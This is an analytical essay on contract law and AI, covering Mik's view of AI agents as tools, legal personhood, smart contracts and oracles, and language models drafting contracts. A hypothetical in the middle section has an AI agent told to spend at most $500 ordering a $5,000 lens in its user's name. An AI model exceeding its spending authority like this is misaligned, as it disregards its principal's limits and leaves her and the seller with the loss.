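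Seng and Tan (2021) reach a similar practical result in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. They would treat software as an instrument of its user, partly because they claim that current systems are "Weak AI" without true autonomy, and they would postpone the question of legal agency until somebody demonstrates "Strong AI". That claim loses force as software improves. Mik's main argument is safer because it rests on what the other party sees. But she leaves some room for doubt. In a seminar abstract on the Chinese University of Hong Kong's website, she asks whether automation could reach a point where one can no longer speak of human participation, and answers only that greater speed and processing power are no reason to abandon the old principles.

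Others object that personhood would not solve the problem. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), calls it neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years, companies, Hindu idols, rivers and other nonhuman persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), conclude that attributing an AI's conduct to people through agency principles serves the practical purposes of personhood without its moral implications.

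### Spending $5,000 on a $500 budget

Suppose a photographer tells an AI agent to buy a camera lens for at most $500. The agent orders a professional lens from an online shop, in her name, at its usual price of $5,000. The common law rules, adapted where necessary, would likely produce the following results.

| Approach | The shop had no idea of the limit | The shop knew of the limit |
|---|---|---|
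| Tool | She owes $5,000 | She probably owes nothing |
| Agent in law | She owes $5,000 if she made the software look authorised | She owes nothing unless she ratifies |
| Legal person buying for itself | The software owes $5,000 | The software owes $5,000, and the shop took the risk |

On Mik's approach, the photographer is in the same position as the users whose AI agents overspent on mobile phones. She has to pay unless the shop had learned of her budget. If it had, she could argue either that there was no agreement or that the shop knew of her mistake.

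Under the agency approach, the result depends on what she did. If she had linked the AI agent to her account at the shop and saved a card there, a court could well find apparent authority. If the shop had never heard of her and relied only on the software's claim that it could spend her money, she would have a good chance of escaping the contract, because agents can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. A shop deceived by a human agent could sue the agent for its loss, but here it would have nobody to sue except perhaps the software's provider. She might also like the lens and ratify the purchase. When prices move quickly, the power to ratify would give her something like the Roman master's option, which is why courts limit the time for ratifying.

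Making the software a legal person would not by itself settle whether its user is bound. A human assistant is a legal person too, and when the assistant overspends, the court must still decide whether the employer is liable. The photographer would escape the contract only if the AI agent was buying for itself. The shop would then have a claim against an entity that may own no more than the $500 she gave it, leaving the shop $4,500 short unless it could recover the lens. Shops would soon ask for payment in advance, insurance or a human guarantor.

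Mik's rule gives the shop the most certainty and the photographer the greatest incentive to supervise. It is hard on her if she is an ordinary consumer who had no way of making the software follow her instructions. A statutory right to cancel might help her. Twigg-Flesner (2023), in *Consumers, Digital Delegates, Contract Formation and Consumer Law*, suggests that the law could prevent the problem by requiring such software to have technical features that put consumers in control, instead of giving them new rights. A spending limit that the payment system enforces, and that the model cannot override, would have stopped this order.

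### The law in late 2026

Under English law, AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot make contracts for themselves, according to *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Australian legislation, like the UNCITRAL Model Law, does not invalidate a contract merely because no human reviewed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes that rule but criticises the fact that AI agents can carry on economic activity without a clear legal status, and proposes that they should have to register first. In Mik's view, AI agents are tools and need no legal status, though a register could help a court find their operators.

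In a non-binding resolution in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". Novelli, Floridi and Sartor find in *AI as Legal Persons* that regulation, particularly in the EU, generally resists extending personhood to AI. Some American states have ruled it out by statute, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

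Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, as CLS Blue Sky Blog reports. Pearson (2026) writes in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* that human shareholders would be optional and that President Milei defends limited liability as "a precondition for their existence". A company without human owners or managers would lack the officeholders on whom Rajagopalan's argument depends. The consequences for contract law would be less unusual. A shop that sold a lens to an Automated Company would have a contract with the company and, as with any small limited company, would need to check whether it could pay.

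## Letting code perform the contract or a language model write it

The spending limit that would have protected the photographer is a small example of code controlling what happens under a contract. Promoters of smart contracts want a program to perform the whole bargain, so that neither side has to trust the other or go to court. The program would run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and nobody controls alone.

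### What the name hides

In her 2017 article, Mik blames much of the confusion on a paper from the 1990s by Nick Szabo, who popularised the term "smart contract". Programmers took over legal words and gave them other meanings. To a lawyer, executing a contract means signing it, but executing a smart contract means running its code. "Validation" on a blockchain confirms only that a transfer followed the network's technical rules, not that the sender owed the money or was acting free of threats. Many smart contracts are lotteries, wallets or games, and are called contracts only because programmers chose that name.

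Mik sees no legal obstacle to a contract written in code. Even Morse code can express agreement, and an exchange of tokens for goods supplies consideration. A stock ticker on a blockchain exchanges nothing, so it isn't a contract. She thinks that in most cases the program is just a tool for performing an agreement the parties made elsewhere. Ordinary law applies either way, so an illegal drug sale remains illegal on a blockchain.

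### Why code cannot guarantee performance

Mik objects to the promise of certainty. Programs contain errors, and in 2016 an attacker exploited one to take more than $60 million from an investment fund called the DAO. In this type of attack, the attacker's program requests a withdrawal from a smart contract. The contract sends the money before updating its record of the balance, so the program can withdraw the same balance again. The underlying blockchain can work perfectly throughout because, as Mik explains in her 2022 paper, the process that checks transfers does not check the quality of the code.

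Promoters reply that anyone can inspect the code. Mik imagines a program whose description promises a fixed monthly payment for a year, while its code diverts 0.1% of each payment to an anonymous account. Most users couldn't find that line, so they would have to trust the coder or hire an auditor, another human intermediary. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would catch many errors, but somebody must still check that the specification matches the bargain.

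A programmer can encode a duty to deliver a box to an address by Friday, but not easily a duty to use "reasonable endeavours". The programmer must first interpret such a term, and courts can spend years arguing over a single word. Mik adds that ambiguity is "a feature not a bug" for contract lawyers, since parties often leave terms loose on purpose so that they can adapt to events.

Once a smart contract is deployed on a blockchain, nobody can edit its code, so it keeps its bugs and goes on paying a price that no longer makes sense. It may also end a contract automatically over a late payment that the seller would have ignored to keep a good customer. Developers can build in a way to replace the code, but then users must trust whoever can replace it. This dilemma is Mik's best argument, because better programmers would not remove it.

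### A flight-delay policy with the wrong arrival time

Suppose a traveller pays £15 for insurance that pays £300 if her flight arrives more than three hours late. The insurer locks £300 worth of tokens in a smart contract. The program cannot detect when the flight arrives, so it gets the arrival time from an oracle, a service that supplies information from outside the blockchain. This oracle uses a commercial database.

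The flight is due at 14:00 and arrives at 17:25, 205 minutes late, but somebody enters 15:25 in the database by mistake. The oracle therefore reports a delay of 85 minutes. Because this is below the threshold of 180, the program returns the £300 to the insurer, even though the code has no bug and nobody has tampered with it.

Using several oracles helps only if they have independent sources. If two out of three must agree and all three read the same database, the traveller still gets nothing. Some networks make oracle operators deposit tokens, which they lose if they report falsely. Mik points out that this deters bribery only if the deposits are worth more than the assets at stake. If 200 passengers hold the same policy, £60,000 depends on one arrival time, and deposits of £10,000 are too small. Deposits also do little about an honest error that most operators share.

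Some facts are harder to check than arrival times, which are public. Mik gives the example of a box of Louis Vuitton bags. A sensor can register that the box has reached the warehouse, but an expert has to examine the stitching to tell whether the bags are genuine.

Whether the insurer still owes the £300 depends on what the parties agreed. They may have an ordinary written policy and use code only to make the payment, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya says may be called an "external" contract. In that case, the insurer promised to pay for a late flight and has not done so. Mik suggests that when a coding error stops performance, "malfunction" is a better word than "breach", because neither party could control it. That seems doubtful for a promise to pay money, since a debtor whose bank transfer fails still owes the debt. The traveller's position is weaker if the code is the whole contract,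 because the insurer may have promised to pay only when the oracle reports a long delay.

### The Law Commission's advice

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) that existing law could support smart contracts without new legislation, although judges would need to develop it gradually, and deeds and cross-border disputes needed more work. It recommended interpreting coded terms by asking what they would mean to a "reasonable coder", someone who knows and understands code.

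According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission distinguished this test from asking what the code meant to a functioning computer. A court could therefore decide that a program's meaning differed from what it did. In the traveller's case, a reasonable coder might conclude that the parties were insuring against a delay and used the oracle's report only as evidence of it. But the traveller presumably can't read code, and another firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, warns that the test may cause particular problems for consumer contracts.

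The Commission also encouraged parties to agree in advance who bears the risk of faulty code and how the code relates to any ordinary wording. Mik had already said that, to avoid disputes, parties would need to accept their chosen oracle's information as true. A clause requiring this would cost the traveller £300, though she could argue that it was unfair under consumer law.

PoliticsHome's *Law Commission seeks views on smart contracts* reports that supporters expect smart contracts to increase efficiency and certainty and to reduce the need for trust. They have a point about small, simple claims. Few people would sue over £300, and an insurer can wear a customer down with forms, so a program that pays promptly when the data are right is valuable even if it sometimes fails. A commentary on JD Supra gives the example of an ice cream van owner whose policy pays 0.3 bitcoin if heavy enough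 rain falls for more than two hours on a summer weekend. The commentary also notes that the Commission, like Mik, considered code ill-suited to terms that require judgement.

Mik and the Commission therefore disagree little about the law. She rejects the stronger claim that code makes courts unnecessary, and the traveller's missing £300 is enough to refute it. Her 2022 paper covers only open blockchains such as Ethereum. On a closed blockchain, a known operator could correct the arrival time, but the traveller would then be trusting the operator, and the insurer could provide the same service from an ordinary server.

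### Documents that bind but do not fit

Someone has to write the flight-delay policy before a program can perform it, and the insurer could now have a language model write it. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik argues that the resulting contract may well be enforceable without being viable (suited to the deal and the law). She considers what would happen if the parties signed such a document without reading it and later had a dispute.

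If the language model's text is nonsense, the parties have no written contract and must prove their agreement some other way. If it has a few faults, a court can often repair it by striking out an unlawful clause, supplying an obvious missing term or correcting the document to match what the parties had agreed. Judges are more reluctant to repair a text with many faults, because they would be writing the contract themselves. A clear but commercially absurd document may be the worst outcome for the parties. Courts don't rewrite clear words to fix a bad bargain, so both sides could end up with a contract that neither wanted.

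This part of her argument holds no matter how good the models become, because it is about how courts treat a bad document. How often models produce bad documents is an empirical question, and she relies on an account of how models work to address it.

### Word prediction and the octopus

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every candidate given the words so far, which Mik writes as P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁), and picks a likely one. She infers that models favour common phrases over suitable ones. For example, an English court set a test for penalty clauses in 1915, and the Supreme Court revised it a century later. Far more text discusses the old test, so a model may draft a clause based on outdated law.

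Mik illustrates the lack of understanding with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, then cuts it and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea!" without knowing what a coconut is. Then the islander falls ill and describes her symptoms. The octopus has never seen such a pattern, so it doesn't reply, and she dies.

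Mik asks whether the octopus could draft a contract for the sale of coconuts. A lawyer would ask whether coconuts rot without refrigeration or break when dropped, and use the answers to decide who bears the loss if they spoil at sea. She argues that in a model, "Store below 30 C" is only a string that affects the next word.

Mik's broadest claim, that models cannot reason, conflicts with the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 and proof-checking software verified. The software rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a model can't pass by combining popular phrases. The proofs also count against her view that word-by-word generation prevents a model from planning a long text. However, they do not show that models draft good contracts. As Mik notes, nobody can "test and run" a contract before signing it, so a model gets no comparable warning that a clause is wrong.

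The octopus thought experiment is a weaker objection to machine drafting than it seems. The buyer needs to know whether the draft deals with spoilage, and anyone can check that by reading it, whether or not the model understands what a coconut is. Under Mik's theory of contract formation, courts look at the output and ignore the computation, and a client can judge a draft in the same way. The octopus had also seen only two people's messages, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal about perishable cargo.

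A simpler version of her objection applies however capable the model is. No drafter can know that this ship's refrigeration is broken, or that the buyer has promised to resell the coconuts by Friday, unless somebody says so. A competent human lawyer asks about such things before drafting. A model can ask too, so much depends on whether it does or just fills the gap with a standard term.

### More training data and longer prompts

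Mik expects little from training models on legal texts. A model trained on excellent contracts would imitate their language better but would still be cut off from the deal at hand ("the octopus will always stay in the water"). Human feedback during training would not help much either, since nobody can label an indemnity good or bad without knowing the transaction. She also asks why anyone would want a blend of a thousand good contracts when they could use one of them.

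The obvious remedy is to put the facts in the prompt, but Mik objects that models react to trivial changes of wording, overlook material in the middle of long prompts and fall back on familiar patterns when the facts are unusual. She adds that a full description of the deal might be longer than the contract. This is true but not a serious objection, because the parties' emails and term sheets already contain much of the description. Her other objections are about how well models perform, and some of her evidence comes from models that were years old when the paper appeared.

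For *Generative Gap Filling*, an experiment from August 2026, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman took real, signed contracts and hid a negotiated term, typically one saying what happens if a certain event occurs. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the missing term, and asked what that term said. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88%. When the researchers rewrote contracts to support the opposite answer, the models' predictions changed accordingly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore the details of a deal and repeat what is popular.

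The results also give Mik some support. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals. Even on the unusual terms, the models beat every group of humans, including lawyers.

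Recovering a term is easier than drafting a contract. The models started with a nearly complete document that reflected the parties' negotiations, while a drafter may have only a few notes. They also had to predict what the parties chose, which may not have been wise or lawful. If a deal depends on ten such terms and a model guesses each correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in about 28% of deals. A lawyer guessing at 59% would do so in about one deal in 200, though lawyers don't have to guess when they draft.

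### Drafting trials and the cost of review

Trials of people using AI for legal work are closer to practice. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Mik cites the March 2025 version of a paper on a follow-up trial of newer tools. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students completed six tasks, including drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model designed to plan before answering, and two with Vincent, a legal tool that retrieves source material. The researchers randomly assigned which tasks each student did with each tool or without AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues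 (2026) report productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, with particularly good results for persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints.

Mik reads the study as showing that the improvement did not appear to extend to contract drafting. Schwarcz seems to have found this puzzling too, since the podcast interview *AI's Doesn't Just Produce Faster Legal Work, It Produces Better Work* has a segment on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) called "The NDA Drafting Paradox". The result fits Mik's view that drafting differs from other legal writing, but it comes from one task, done by students with tools that were well out of date by late 2026. NDAs are also so standardised that good templates are easy to find, which leaves a model little room to help.

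Mik's practical case against generating contracts with a language model relies on a comparison with templates. A model saves time on writing but not on reading. If a law firm changes six clauses of a trusted 40-clause template, a senior lawyer can concentrate on those six and their effect on the rest. If a model writes the contract from scratch, the lawyer has to check all 40 clauses and how they fit together, and the polished wording makes mistakes harder to spot. A template is therefore cheaper for routine deals, and she thinks a model is too unreliable for unusual ones.

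This argument is convincing against generating a contract from a blank page, but a lawyer can also choose the template and ask the model to propose the six changes, which software can then mark for review. Mik doubts that a model could pick the right template or provisions from a collection, but the lawyer can pick them instead. Her comparison also assumes that the user has a good template and someone competent to check the result. As she acknowledges, many people sign documents they found online without reading them. A market trader who sells coconuts using such a document might well get a better contract from a model, particularly one that prompts the trader to specify how the coconuts will be transported.
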